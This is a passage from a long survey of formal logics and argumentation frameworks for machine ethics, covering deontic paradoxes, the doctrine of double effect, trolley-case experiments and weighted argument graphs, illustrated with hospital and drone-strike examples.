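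Benzmüller and colleagues found the same structure in European data protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully, and it must erase data that it has processed unlawfully. Suppose a contract also requires the company to keep lawfully processed data, and the company has processed Peter's data unlawfully. By axiom K, the duty to process data lawfully and the duty to keep lawfully processed data together imply a duty to keep Peter's data. But because the company processed his data unlawfully, it also has a duty to erase it. A theorem prover found the contradiction within a few milliseconds. It also proved an obligation to kill Mary, who was listed as a person in the example but had no other role in it.

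### Making duties conditional

One repair is to write the condition into the operator, so that O(q/p) means "q is obligatory, given p". In Lennart Åqvist's System E, designers rank possible worlds (complete ways things might be) from better to worse. O(q/p) is true exactly when q holds in all the best of the worlds where p holds.

In the best of three possible worlds, Smith kills nobody; in the middle one, he kills Jones gently; and in the worst, he kills him cruelly. Smith ought not to kill, because the best world contains no killing. If he does kill, he ought to do it gently, because the middle world is the better of the two in which he kills. Both statements are true together, and "Smith ought to kill Jones" is false. When Benzmüller and colleagues reran the data protection case in System E, a program found a model that satisfied all the premises, and the duty to kill Mary no longer followed.

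The drawback of this repair is that, in System E, "Smith kills Jones" and "given that he kills, he ought to kill gently" do not together imply an unconditional duty to kill gently. The program's users have to include what has already happened when they ask what ought to be done. If they leave out the violation in the data protection case, System E's axioms imply a duty to keep Peter's data, because in the best worlds the company processed it lawfully. The axioms imply a duty to erase the data only when the condition includes the violation.

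System E also has O(p/p) as an axiom, so "given that Smith kills Jones, he ought to kill Jones" is a theorem. This means only that the best worlds in which Smith kills Jones are worlds in which he kills Jones, but it would still look alarming in a justification that a judge had to read.

### The Rensselaer calculus

The Rensselaer group's own answer to both failures is the deontic cognitive event calculus. Its first-order core is the event calculus, in which events start or end lasting states. On top of this sit the intensional operators:

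| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P(a, t, φ) | At time t, agent a perceives that φ. |
| K(a, t, φ) | Agent a knows that φ. |
| B(a, t, φ) | Agent a believes that φ. |
| D(a, t, φ) | Agent a desires that φ. |
| I(a, t, φ) | Agent a intends that φ. |
| S(a, b, t, φ) | Agent a tells agent b that φ. |
| C(t, φ) | It is common knowledge that φ. |
| O(a, t, φ, χ) | Given φ, agent a ought to bring about χ, where χ says that an action happens or doesn't happen. |

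Logical operators can be nested, so the calculus can express that a commander knows that a human operator believes something. Three of the inference rules show how much the details matter.

Under the rule for testimony, if one agent tells another that φ, the listener comes to believe that the speaker believes φ, but doesn't automatically believe φ. An adjudicator needs this caution when a drone may be faulty.

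The rules for perception are much less cautious. An agent knows whatever it perceives, and whatever it knows is true, so perception is never mistaken. A designer must therefore record an unreliable camera's output as a belief or a message. If it were recorded as a perception, the logic would treat the camera's errors as facts.

A third rule turns duties into intentions. If an agent believes that φ, believes that φ obliges it to do something, and really is under that obligation, then it knows that it intends to do it. This is a good specification for a robot but a false description of people, since many recognise a duty and ignore it. The group has used a dialect of the calculus to model akrasia, which is giving in to temptation against one's own principles. But a program that applied the rule to a gunman would infer that he intends to obey any law he knows about.

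Agents in this calculus also know everything that can be proved from what they know. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that humans aren't like this and say the idealisation fits deliberate agents such as organisations. It would be harsh on the drone operator, because if ten facts he knew jointly implied that the man was the caretaker, the calculus would count him as knowingly aiming at a caretaker even if he had never drawn that conclusion.

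They state that their conditional O blocks the standard contradictions, including gentle murder, but they don't work through them. It blocks gentle murder because none of the rules they list lets us infer, from a duty to perform an act, a duty to do what the act logically involves, so line 7 has no counterpart. This also blocks good inferences. The listed rules do not yield a duty to inject a drug from a duty to inject it slowly, so someone has to add that duty separately.

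### Double effect, clause by clause

The doctrine of double effect needs almost everything in this language. In the 2017 version, an act must satisfy five clauses.

| Clause | Requirement | What the logic must express |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The act is not forbidden in itself. | Duty |
| 2 | Its net benefit exceeds a fixed threshold. | Time and the effects of acts |
| 3 | The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones. | Intention |
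| 4 | The bad effects are not a means to the good ones. | Causation and time |
| 5 | The agent would rather not be in a situation that calls for the act. | What would be true if things were different |

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord formalised all but the fifth. The second clause becomes an inequality:

Σ from y = t + 1 to H of [ Σ μ(f, y) over states f that the act starts − Σ μ(f, y) over states f that the act ends ] > γ

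The act takes place at time t, and the horizon H is the last moment that counts. The function μ assigns each state a value at each moment, positive for good states and negative for bad ones, and γ is the threshold. Suppose a drug lets a patient breathe freely, worth 3 an hour, but causes nausea, worth −1 an hour, and the horizon is four hours away. The net benefit is 4 × (3 − 1) = 8, so the drug passes if γ is below 8. The minus sign in the formula makes ending a bad state count as a gain.

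The choice of horizon can decide the outcome. If the nausea lasts for days after the drug stops helping, a four-hour horizon leaves out most of the harm.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that a designer can't drop the intention clause and rely on values alone. In their example, two self-driving cars each have to hit either a human or a dog. Both cars have the same values and available actions, and both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only that car's action violates the doctrine. Intentions also can't be inferred from high values, since most people would value a million dollars highly without intending to win it. The doctrine can therefore be checked only on a system whose intentions are accessible. An opaque network that maps sensor readings to actions doesn't meet this condition, and asking it what it intends helps only if it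 reports honestly.

The clause about means is the hardest of the four to get right. The paper's test is to delete every premise that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect, then check whether the good effect still follows. If it doesn't, the bad effect was a means. By this test, a stone thrown at a window counts as a means of breaking it, because without the stone the window doesn't break.

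But the test fails when both effects fall on the same object. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, who call their definition a first cut, concede this with the example of a bat that hits a window. A hospital would need a better definition, because the same drug makes a patient feel sick and lets him breathe freely. Without the premises about the patient, the program can no longer prove that he breathes freely. If the nausea comes first, it therefore counts as a means to his recovery, and the doctrine forbids the drug.

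### Two trolleys in 2017

The formalisation was tested on two trolley problems, thought experiments that philosophers and psychologists use to study moral judgement. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people who cannot move in time. In the first scenario, an agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, there is no switch, but the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a person in front of it, which kills that person.

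The program approved the switch and rejected the push, and the cases differed only on the clause about means. The switch would save the two people even if no one were on the side track, but the push saves them only because the person pushed stops the trolley.

| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulae describing the case | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the act | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the act | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
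| Checking the clause about means | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Verdict | Permissible | Not permissible |

ShadowProver took another 0.57 seconds to check the clauses on prohibition and intention for both scenarios together, bringing the total to a little over four seconds. This was an achievement in 2017, because earlier formal treatments of the doctrine either had no implementation or lacked intensional operators.

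The achievement was also narrow. Each death counted as −1, the threshold was 0.5, and the agent received the duty to save the two people as a premise. Read literally, the net-benefit formula also gives throwing the switch a negative score, because the act starts one death and ends none (the two people on the main track were still alive). Comparing the runs with and without the act corrects this by counting the benefit of one death instead of two.

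Govindarajulu and Bringsjord chose the doctrine partly because a large study by Marc Hauser and colleagues found that ordinary people's answers to such dilemmas conform to it. They also cite an experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which people judged a dilemma differently when the agent was a robot. So even a perfect model of how people judge each other might not produce the verdicts people want from a machine.

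### Keeping the choice of logic open

Benzmüller and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon settle on the right deontic logic, so their framework, LogiKEy, makes it easy to switch between logics. It encodes each one in higher-order logic, which can generalise over properties and functions as well as individuals. A sentence of an encoded logic becomes a function that returns true or false for each possible world. The conditional duty O(q/p) becomes the statement that, for every world w, if p holds in w and w is at least as good as every other world where p holds, then q holds in w.

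All of System E takes about 30 lines of code in Isabelle/HOL, a widely used proof assistant. Existing provers handle the proofs, so nobody has to write a new one for each logic.

The most ambitious test so far is an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. It starts from the claim "I act for some purpose". To achieve any purpose I need freedom and well-being, so I must regard them as necessary goods and claim a right to them. Gewirth concludes that every agent who acts for purposes has the same right. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) formalised the argument by combining conditional duties, necessity, generalisation over purposes and a treatment of the word "I", which refers to whoever is speaking. They verified the steps with the proof assistant Isabelle, and found and repaired some minor gaps.

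Gewirth's argument would be hard to express in propositional logic without losing what makes it interesting. The machine verified that the conclusion follows from his premises together with axioms the researchers added, for example about how goodness relates to action. A critic who rejects one of those axioms can still reject the conclusion.

The flexibility brings extra work, because each translation needs a mathematical proof that it is faithful, meaning that exactly the same sentences are valid before and after. Someone also has to choose between two logics when they lead to different verdicts. In a hospital, that choice is a decision about patients, and the ethics board may not realise that the engineers are making it.

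### Logics that always reach an answer

Other researchers use a less expressive logic so that the program is certain to finish. STIT logics, named after the phrase "seeing to it that", describe what agents can bring about by their choices. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) uses the example of two cyclists, Jade and Kai, who ride towards each other in Britain. Each can keep left or right, so there are four possible outcomes. Jade's choice rules out two, but she can't prevent a collision on her own. The logic has one operator for what Jade sees to, another for what she ought to see to, and a third for what is settled whatever anyone chooses.

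Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello made an early attempt to automate this kind of logic in 2005, but their program had no search procedure that was sure to stop. Lyon and van Berkel supply one. For any formula, it returns either a proof or a counter-model (a small situation in which the formula is false).

They illustrate this with Yara, who has promised to return a hammer by noon and could get there in time by walking. When asked whether she must walk, the procedure returns a counter-model in which she keeps her promise without walking. If walking is the only way to arrive by noon, it returns a proof that she must. A counter-model is also useful to a doctor, because it may show an overlooked way of meeting the duty.

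The logic is propositional, so it cannot express "every patient". It covers a single moment and leaves out belief and intention, so it cannot express most of the doctrine of double effect. Its "ought" obeys the same principles as the O of standard deontic logic, so the gentle murder premises still contradict each other, and it cannot represent one agent with two conflicting duties without contradiction. A method that eventually finishes can also be too slow. For traditional STIT logics with several agents, the worst-case time grows at least exponentially with the length of the formula, and Lyon and van Berkel say that such methods may not suit decisions that must be fast.

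### Is first-order logic enough after all?

In his doctoral thesis, *Rigorous Deductive Argumentation for Socially Relevant Issues*, Wehr (2015) argues that contentious public questions need no new logic. He applies classical first-order logic, with only superficial extensions, to questions that are vague, subjective and short of data, such as whether Canada should legalise assisted suicide. He wants the connection between a formula and its meaning to be as simple as possible, so that critics can tell exactly what they are asked to accept. An author who needs an idea from a logic of necessity or knowledge can add it as a premise.

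The caretaker example shows that he has a point. A designer can write the operator's belief in first-order logic by quantifying over situations:

∀s (Compatible(operator, s) → Fighter(desk(s), s))

In every situation s compatible with what the operator believes, whoever sits at the desk in s is a fighter in s. The man at the desk is the caretaker in the actual situation, but not necessarily in the others, so it doesn't follow that the operator believes the caretaker is a fighter. The error came from treating "believes" as a simple relation, which first-order logic doesn't require.

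So the Rensselaer group's argument is stronger against careless uses of first-order logic than against first-order logic itself. The group's better reason for a richer language is practical, because first-order formulae need many extra variables and become hard to read when they describe agents' beliefs about one another's intentions over time. Spelling out all the inference rules is also slow, which is partly why the group built ShadowProver.

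Wehr has a different user in mind, which explains much of the disagreement. His users write arguments for other people to criticise, and they have plenty of time. For them, a simple logic and a long list of visible premises are an advantage. An adjudicator that must work out what three drones believe about a gunman's plans has far less time, and nobody will write its premises by hand.

### Rules or worlds?

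The situations in that formula are possible worlds, which the Rensselaer group explicitly rejects. The group holds that "believes" and "ought" get all their meaning from the inference rules, an approach called proof-theoretic semantics. LogiKEy and the STIT logics instead use models, which are mathematical structures that determine which sentences are true. The three ranked worlds in the gentle murder example form such a model.

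If operators are defined by rules alone, designers who need a new attitude, such as regret, can add an operator with suitable rules without first deciding how regret relates to a set of possible worlds. Readers can also inspect each rule directly, whereas a ranking of worlds may hide a moral judgement about which outcomes are better.

Not every set of rules makes sense. The philosopher Arthur Prior made this point in 1960 with an invented connective, "tonk". One rule allows anyone to infer "A tonk B" from A, and another allows anyone to infer B from "A tonk B". With both rules, any statement follows from any other. Defenders of rules reply that the rules for introducing a symbol must match the rules for using it, and tonk's don't. That is a good reply, but designers then have to show that their own rules match. A model is a more familiar safeguard. If every rule preserves truth in a model,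 no one can use the rules to derive a contradiction from premises that are true in it.

Models can also show that something does *not* follow. A designer may test whether an agent intends harm by searching for a proof of harmful intent. If the search finds nothing, there may be no proof, or the program may have stopped too early. A counter-model shows that no proof exists, but model finders can't always produce one. One student project found that the model finders in Isabelle gave no response for a STIT logic with time, because the logic requires infinite models and the tools search only finite ones.

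The usual possible-worlds models are often criticised because their agents believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, which no human does. The Rensselaer calculus has an explicit rule with the same effect, so this criticism doesn't favour it over possible worlds.

The two approaches could be combined, since models can be added later to a rule-based calculus, and a model-based logic needs inference rules to produce proofs. Logicians have already proved that the rules and models of System E agree exactly. A system that decides on lethal force ought to use a logic with such a proof, and the 2017 paper doesn't give one for the deontic cognitive event calculus.

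### What the extra power costs

One drawback of a richer logic is that a program may not always be able to determine whether a formula follows, even with unlimited time. The third column below shows whether a program can always do so for each logic.

| Logic | What it can express | Always a yes or no? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional | Whole sentences and their combinations | Yes | No individuals, so no "every patient" |
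| System E, propositional version | Conditional duties | Yes | Facts don't turn conditional duties into plain ones |
| Deontic STIT | Choices and duties of several agents | Yes | One moment, no beliefs, no conflicting duties |
| First-order | Individuals, "all" and "some" | No | Beliefs and duties need careful encoding |
| Deontic cognitive event calculus | Attitudes, duties, time and events | No | Idealised agents, and no models to test the rules against |
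| Higher-order, as in LogiKEy | Many combined logics, generalisation over properties | No | Someone must choose a logic and prove the translation faithful |

Many individual questions in these logics still have quick proofs, as the trolley cases did, so a "no" in that column is less damaging than it sounds. For a life-and-death system, the bigger problem may be that every new operator requires premises that somebody has to supply. A lock that stops a robot from ending life support without authorisation needs one fact from a hospital record. A program that applies the doctrine of double effect also needs a premise about what the agent intends, which no sensor measures. The simpler logic is better for the hospital lock, since a richer one would only add premises that could be wrong. But it isn't enough for a reviewer of military strikes, because the dispute is often about whether a death was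 intended or merely foreseen.

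## How can a logic give a verdict when arguments conflict and evidence changes?

A drone reports that there are civilians in a building, and a radar unit reports that there are none. If a program stores both reports as premises, it can use classical logic to prove that destroying the building is permitted. Let C stand for "There are civilians inside" and P for "Destroying the building is permitted".

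| Line | Formula | In English | What licenses the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | There are civilians inside. | Premise (the drone's report) |
| 2 | ¬C | There are no civilians inside. | Premise (the radar's report) |
| 3 | C ∨ P | There are civilians inside, or destroying the building is permitted. | Disjunction introduction, from 1 |
| 4 | P | Destroying the building is permitted. | Disjunctive syllogism, from 2 and 3 |

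Each step is sensible on its own. If C is true, then "C or P" is true whatever P means, and if "C or P" is true while C is false, P must be true. But the derivation works for any P, so everything follows from a contradiction, which logicians call explosion. A proof checker won't prevent this, because every step follows the rules.

Paraconsistent logics prevent explosion by disallowing one of these steps, usually the last. The program can then continue reasoning, but it still has both reports and no basis for choosing between them.

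The Rensselaer group keeps the reports apart instead. In its calculus, the premises are that the drone believes C and that the radar believes ¬C, which are consistent because two agents can disagree. Bringsjord and colleagues also let a single agent hold contradictory beliefs, so that they can represent a faulty sensor. But agents in this calculus believe whatever follows from their beliefs, so a drone that believed both C and ¬C would believe every claim. This does little harm unless the adjudicator treats the drone's beliefs as evidence for whichever claim is in dispute. The adjudicator must still decide what to believe about the civilians.

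### Taking a conclusion back

In classical logic, new premises also never remove a conclusion: if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ φ for any further premises Δ. This property suits mathematics better than medicine. Suppose a program has proved that a patient should get a drug, because he has an infection and patients with that infection should get it. The program can still prove this after it learns that he is allergic to the drug.

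A designer could limit the rule to patients without an allergy. But the rule has many other exceptions, such as pregnancy, kidney failure and interactions with other drugs, and the program would have to prove that none of them applied before it could treat anyone.

In defeasible reasoning, a program draws a conclusion when it has a good reason and no information to the contrary, and withdraws it if such information arrives. In 1980, Raymond Reiter's default logic and John McCarthy's circumscription formalized this idea in different ways. *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* acknowledges the virtues of both but objects that neither has operators for attitudes such as believing, and that circumscription doesn't produce arguments people can easily follow. The second objection matters because a doctor who sees a recommendation change will want to know which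 argument defeated which.

### One drug, four arguments

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set out to make a science of the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. His framework consists of a set of arguments and a relation that states which arguments attack which. It can be drawn as a graph with an arrow for each attack. Suppose four arguments reach a hospital's adjudicator one after another:

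- **A:** The patient has an infection that the drug cures, so give him the drug.
- **B:** His record lists an allergy to the drug, so the infection is not a good enough reason to give it.
- **C:** The record belongs to another patient with the same name, so it's no evidence of an allergy.
- **D:** A rescan of his wristband matches the record, so the record is his after all.

Suppose argument B attacks A, C attacks B, and D attacks C. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set S if S contains an attacker of each argument that attacks it. Dung writes F(S) for the set of all arguments acceptable with respect to S. To find out what to accept, the program starts from the empty set ∅. F(∅) contains the arguments that nothing attacks, which here is only D. Applying F again adds the arguments that these defend, which here is B, because D attacks C. The program repeats this until nothing changes,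 and here it accepts B and D. The result is called the grounded extension, and it is the least fixed point of F.

| Arguments so far | F(∅) | F(F(∅)), which is also the grounded extension | Does the case for the drug stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | {A} | {A} | Yes |
| A, B | {B} | {B} | No |
| A, B, C | {C} | {A, C} | Yes |
| A, B, C, D | {D} | {B, D} | No |

The program doesn't delete B when C defeats it, so B can return as soon as D defeats C. The calculation is also quick. Every pass except the last adds at least one argument, so a hundred arguments need at most about a hundred passes.

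The verdict depends heavily on which arguments attack which. One could argue that C also attacks D, since the two disagree about whose record it is. Then every argument has an attacker, so F(∅) is empty, and so is the grounded extension. Dung illustrates this with Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker (and so presumably a pacifist) and a Republican (and so presumably not), which leaves a cautious reasoner with no conclusion about whether he was a pacifist.

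A bolder reasoner can use preferred extensions, which are the largest sets whose members don't attack one another and which defend all their members. If C and D attack each other, there are two such sets, {A, C} and {B, D}, and the drug is acceptable in one of them. A hospital that let its robot act on any preferred extension could therefore give a patient a drug he may be allergic to. The grounded extension is safer for an act that could kill, although it will sometimes leave a doctor without a recommendation.

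Dung accepts that nobody can formally prove that his theory is the right one. He supports it by showing that Reiter's default logic and several other systems are special cases of it, and that it captures solutions to problems from economics, such as how to pair people off so that no two would rather leave their partners for each other. This is good evidence that the theory is general, but whether its verdicts are wise depends on the arguments people put into it.

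### What is inside an argument?

Dung deliberately ignores the internal structure of arguments. Bringsjord and colleagues object that this lets something count as an argument even if it has no particular content and follows no particular inference rules. In the hospital example, D defeats C because someone drew an arrow from D to C. The graph would be the same if the nurse had scanned the wrong wristband, and its arguments contain no steps that a machine or a doctor could check.

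Modgil and Prakken (2014), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, agree that the abstract theory gives no guidance on how to build arguments. Their framework, ASPIC+, adds the missing structure and then applies Dung's method to the resulting graph. A designer chooses a formal language and sorts the premises into axioms, which nobody may attack, and ordinary premises, which are uncertain. The designer also lists strict inference rules, which guarantee their conclusions, and defeasible rules, which only create a presumption. An opponent can then attack an argument in three places.

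| Where the attack lands | The argument | The attack |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary premise | The laboratory found bacteria in the patient's blood. | The laboratory mixed up two samples. |
| The conclusion of a defeasible step | So he has an infection. | A more thorough test found no infection. |
| The defeasible step itself | Bacteria in a sample usually mean an infection. | The needle was dirty, so in this case they don't. |

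Nobody can attack a strict step, because anyone who accepts its premises must accept its conclusion. Preferences between arguments also matter, because an attack may fail if the argument under attack is stronger.

An argument graph that leaves out the arguments' internal structure can also hide a contradiction. An adjudicator might accept both that a patient is on the ward and that he is in the operating theatre. These statements are "directly consistent" because neither is the negation of the other, but they lead to a contradiction under a strict rule that nobody on the ward is in the theatre. Modgil and Prakken give conditions under which this cannot happen, but the guarantee holds only for systems that meet them.

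Bringsjord and colleagues aren't satisfied with ASPIC+ either. They argue that defeasible rules, which only create a presumption, conflict with their fifth requirement, that a machine must be able to check every inference. This objection is weak, because a defeasible rule in ASPIC+ has stated premises and a stated conclusion, so a program can check whether an argument has applied it correctly. The program can't check whether the rule is a good one, but the same is true of their own patterns for arguing by analogy. They make a better objection about software, pointing out that a survey of implemented argumentation systems concentrates on decidable problems, whereas most of the problems that interest them are undecidable.

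Assumption-based argumentation builds arguments in a simpler way. All its rules are strict, and everything doubtful goes into assumptions. An opponent attacks an assumption by deriving its contrary. The hospital's four arguments become four rules, with the assumptions in italics:

- Give the drug ← he has the infection, *he has no allergy*
- He has an allergy ← the record lists one, *the record is his*
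- The record is not his ← another patient has the same name, *nobody has confirmed the match*
- Someone has confirmed the match ← the rescan matched

D attacks C because C assumes that nobody has confirmed the match, and C doesn't attack back because the rule about the rescan assumes nothing. A designer who knows that scanners fail would add to that rule the assumption that this scanner works, which an engineer could then attack.

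Modgil and Prakken defend the use of defeasible rules, even though everything doubtful can be written as an assumption instead. They say that people jump to conclusions and then argue about them, so a system that works the same way is easier to follow. They add that, according to some critics, translating everything into strict rules can give odd results. For a hospital, the choice of method may matter less than whether someone has recorded the doubt at all, because neither method can account for a faulty scanner that nobody thought to question.

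### Hal, Carla and the insulin

In the drug case, everyone wants the patient to recover and the dispute is about facts. But people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do, as in a well-known example that Atkinson and Bench-Capon discuss in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without it. Carla, also diabetic, has some at home. May Hal break in and take it, and if he does, must he compensate her?

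In a value-based argumentation framework, each argument carries the value it promotes or protects. In the case of Hal and Carla, the values are Hal's life, Carla's life, and the freedom that money gives each of them. Each audience ranks the values, and an attack fails for an audience that ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. Factual arguments carry the value "truth", which every audience must rank first because people can't choose the facts as they can choose what to want.

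The case produces thirteen arguments. For audiences that rank each person's life above that person's freedom, they lead to these results:

| Who has money? | Hal should take the insulin if the audience ranks | He should compensate Carla if the audience ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | his life above hers | (he can't) |
| Only Carla | his life above her freedom | (he can't) |
| Only Hal | his life above her freedom | her life above his freedom |
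| Both | his life above her freedom | her freedom above his |

Atkinson and Bench-Capon identify the moral point of view with an audience that ranks the two lives equally and puts both above either person's freedom. For this audience, Hal should take Carla's insulin unless neither of them has money, because Carla would then die if he took it. He must compensate her only if he has money and she has none.

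But Hal doesn't know whether Carla has money. If he has none himself and takes her insulin, he can't tell whether she will buy more or die. Atkinson and Bench-Capon conclude that taking it is "morally excusable", though he can't be sure that it is morally correct. If it weren't excusable, he would have to leave the insulin even if Carla could easily replace it, which would put her money above his life. This argument is reasonable when Carla is about as likely to have money as not. The excuse would be weak if Hal were almost certain that she was penniless, but a ranking of values can't represent that probability.

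In *Automating Argumentation for Deliberation in Cases of Conflict of Interest*, Chorley, Bench-Capon and McBurney turned the case into a Java program. They had to add the shops' opening hours because the earlier description let Hal simply buy insulin, which the story rules out. Programming exposes gaps like this, which people overlook in prose. Recording four facts about each person gives 256 possible states.

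Before it recommends an act, the program checks whether the act might lead to a state the agent wants to avoid, whether the other person might fail to cooperate, and whether every state that could follow would be worse than the present one. It does this partly by working out what the other person has reason to do. In the run that Chorley and colleagues describe, both people have money and are selfish. Hal takes the insulin, and the program then generates twelve more arguments about what each should do next. The program assumes that the agent knows which state it is in, so it leaves out the uncertainty that made Hal's choice hard.

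### Preferences that depend on the case

A fixed ranking of values is also too rigid for a hospital. Always ranking life above freedom would allow doctors to force treatment on any patient who refuses it, while the reverse ranking would require them to respect a delirious patient's refusal.

rAIson, a platform from the start-up Argument Theory, lets preferences depend on circumstances. Moraitis, Spanoudakis and Kakas (2026), in *RAISON*, who all work with the company, explain that an expert answers questions in ordinary language and the platform turns the answers into rules for Gorgias, an argumentation engine. Their worked example is an agent that negotiates a salary. When an offer is close to the expected salary, the agent has one argument for refusing it and another for accepting it. Three further rules settle the conflict:

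1. Prefer refusing.
2. Prefer accepting if planned raises will bring the salary well above the expected level within two years.
3. When rules 1 and 2 conflict, follow rule 2.

Preferences are themselves arguments, so they can conflict, and other preferences can rank them. A hospital could use this structure to say that respecting a refusal normally comes before treatment, that treatment comes first if the patient is delirious, and that this exception overrides the general rule.

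Such policies can still have gaps. The salary agent has a rule for refusing low offers, but the policy doesn't rank it against the rule for accepting offers close to the expected salary. If someone described an offer with good planned raises as both low and close, the agent would have acceptable arguments for both accepting and refusing it. In an emergency ward, where categories often overlap, a gap like this could leave a nurse with two opposite instructions.

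Moraitis and colleagues claim "absolute reliability" for the platform's reasoning. Even if they are right, this means only that the engine follows its policy. If the policy lacked a necessary exception, the engine would get every case that needed it wrong. They say that rAIson can handle several dozen options and several hundred decision rules. They cite medical uses of the Gorgias engine, including gynaecological diagnosis and the classification of medical devices. For rAIson itself, they cite lower-stakes applications, namely a toolbox for finding the roots of equations and a student's project on deploying computer systems in a government ministry. They report no error rates for any of these applications. The platform may be useful, but the salary example is little evidence of how it would perform when a patient's life is at stake.

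### Ten likely premises

Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin trace formal argumentation to work done in the early 1990s by John Pollock, the philosopher who built OSCAR, and a few others. Dung presents Pollock's theory as an example of grounded reasoning. OSCAR received a list of statements and a question to answer. Each statement had a strength between 0 and 1, where 1 meant certainty. An argument could defeat a statement with a strength below 1 if it relied only on stronger statements. Pollock insisted that these strengths were not probabilities.

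He adopted the weakest-link rule, under which the conclusion of a deductive argument is as strong as its weakest premise:

strength of conclusion = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Suppose the case for a strike needs ten premises, for instance that the man is armed, that he is the man in the photograph, and that nobody else is in the room. Under the weakest-link rule, if each premise has strength 0.9, so does the conclusion, and the argument beats a one-premise argument of strength 0.85 against the strike. But if 0.9 is the probability of each premise and the premises are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. So at least one premise is probably false, and if so, the argument gives no reason to believe the conclusion, though the conclusion might still be true.

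The rule gives an argument the highest probability that probability theory allows. Several statements can't be more likely to be true together than the least likely of them is alone, so the probability that all ten are true is at most 0.9. It is 0.9 only if the ten are always true or false together, as they might be if they all came from one camera that either works or doesn't. In every other case the rule overrates the argument, usually by more when the argument is longer.

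A rule that goes by the strongest argument can underestimate the support for a conclusion when several arguments favour it. Suppose a building is as likely as not to contain a fighter, and two independent witnesses, each right 80 per cent of the time, say that it does. Each report multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 16:1, a probability of about 0.94. The strongest-argument rule ignores the second report and stays at 0.8. If three such witnesses say yes and a fourth, who is right 90 per cent of the time, says no, the odds are 64:9 in favour, or a probability of about 0.88. The strongest-argument rule would still conclude that the building contains no fighter, because the most reliable witness said no.

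Ranks also don't account for how common something was to begin with. If only one building in a hundred contains a fighter, two agreeing witnesses raise the probability to just 14 per cent. An adjudicator who sees two strong arguments on the same side could easily approve a strike on a building that probably contains no fighter.

People who still prefer ranks usually do so because the probabilities don't exist. Nobody has counted how often a man who looks like this one, in a street like this one, turns out to be a fighter. Writing 0.9 would make a guess look like a measurement, whereas "likely" makes it clear that the estimate is vague. The Rensselaer group's strength levels are ranks of this kind.

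Calculating probabilities also requires knowing how the premises depend on one another. Ten yes-or-no premises have 1,024 possible combinations, so a complete description needs 1,023 numbers. Designers can use fewer if they know which premises are independent, but a wrong guess can cause serious errors. For example, if the two witnesses are drones running the same faulty software, the second report adds nothing, so the right answer is the cruder rule's 0.8 and the calculated 0.94 is dangerously high.

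*Argument-based inductive logics* adds that people rarely use probabilities and usually get them wrong when they do. It cites the "Linda problem", in which people read a description of a politically active woman and judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But these mistakes are a better reason to explain results to people in words than to stop a machine from calculating probabilities. A machine can multiply ten numbers correctly, and an officer about to approve a strike would surely want to know that the result was 0.35.

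It is sensible to use probabilities where someone has measured them. A hospital that has tested its wristband scanners knows how often they fail, and it can combine that rate with other measured rates into a single premise for the adjudicator. Ranks are easier to defend for the other premises, especially moral ones, because it is hard to say what a 90 per cent chance that a patient's refusal is binding would mean. Even with ranks, an adjudicator shouldn't treat an argument with ten doubtful premises as equal to an argument with only one.

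### Nine against seven

*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* applies numerical weights to an ethical conflict. A care robot brings medicine to a seriously ill patient with reduced mental capacity, who refuses it. Without weights, the program finds two acceptable solutions. The robot can give the medicine for the patient's good or withhold it to respect his autonomy. If he had not refused, a single solution would satisfy both principles.

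The researchers then attach weights to facts, but deliberately not to principles. The risk of physical harm gets 7 out of 10, and the patient's refusal gets 9. Their program also follows the weakest-link rule, so a conclusion takes the lowest weight among the facts used to derive it. Giving the medicine therefore gets 7 and withholding it gets 9, so the paper "slightly" recommends withholding it, though a human may overrule this.

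The program also has an "inconsistency budget", which lets users ignore attacks up to a chosen weight. With a budget of 7, it finds a third solution that keeps both principles but supports both giving the medicine and withholding it. This solution is useless as an instruction, but the budget it requires gives some idea of how serious the conflict is. The measure is rough because the program counts only the heaviest attack it ignores, so ignoring two attacks of weight 7 requires a budget of 7, and ignoring twenty would require the same.

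Leaving the principles unweighted still ranks them. Comparing 9 with 7 treats one point of reluctance as equal to one point of danger, which is already a moral judgement about autonomy and welfare. The calculation also puts the patient's mental capacity in the wrong place. A doctor would ask whether he is able to refuse, but here reduced capacity adds to the risk score and leaves the refusal at full weight.

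This invented patient is the paper's only ethical test case, although the researchers hope to apply the method to medical triage. The result is also fragile, because it depends on setting his risk at 70 per cent. Earlier in the paper, a patient with the same scores for illness and mental capacity has a risk of 95 per cent. If this patient's risk were also 95 per cent, the program would slightly recommend giving him the medicine.

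## What happened when such a system was run on a case?

The Rensselaer group has published one life-and-death case twice, in 2021 and 2024, with a different method of adjudication each time. In both versions, sensors disagree about the people in a building, and an adjudicator must decide what to believe. The men inside turn out to be working on a car engine, and both papers report a verdict in their favour. Both verdicts are right, but the 2021 verdict depends on a sensor that was wrong, and the 2024 verdict depends on a rule that somebody wrote by hand.

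### Four reports about a former hospital

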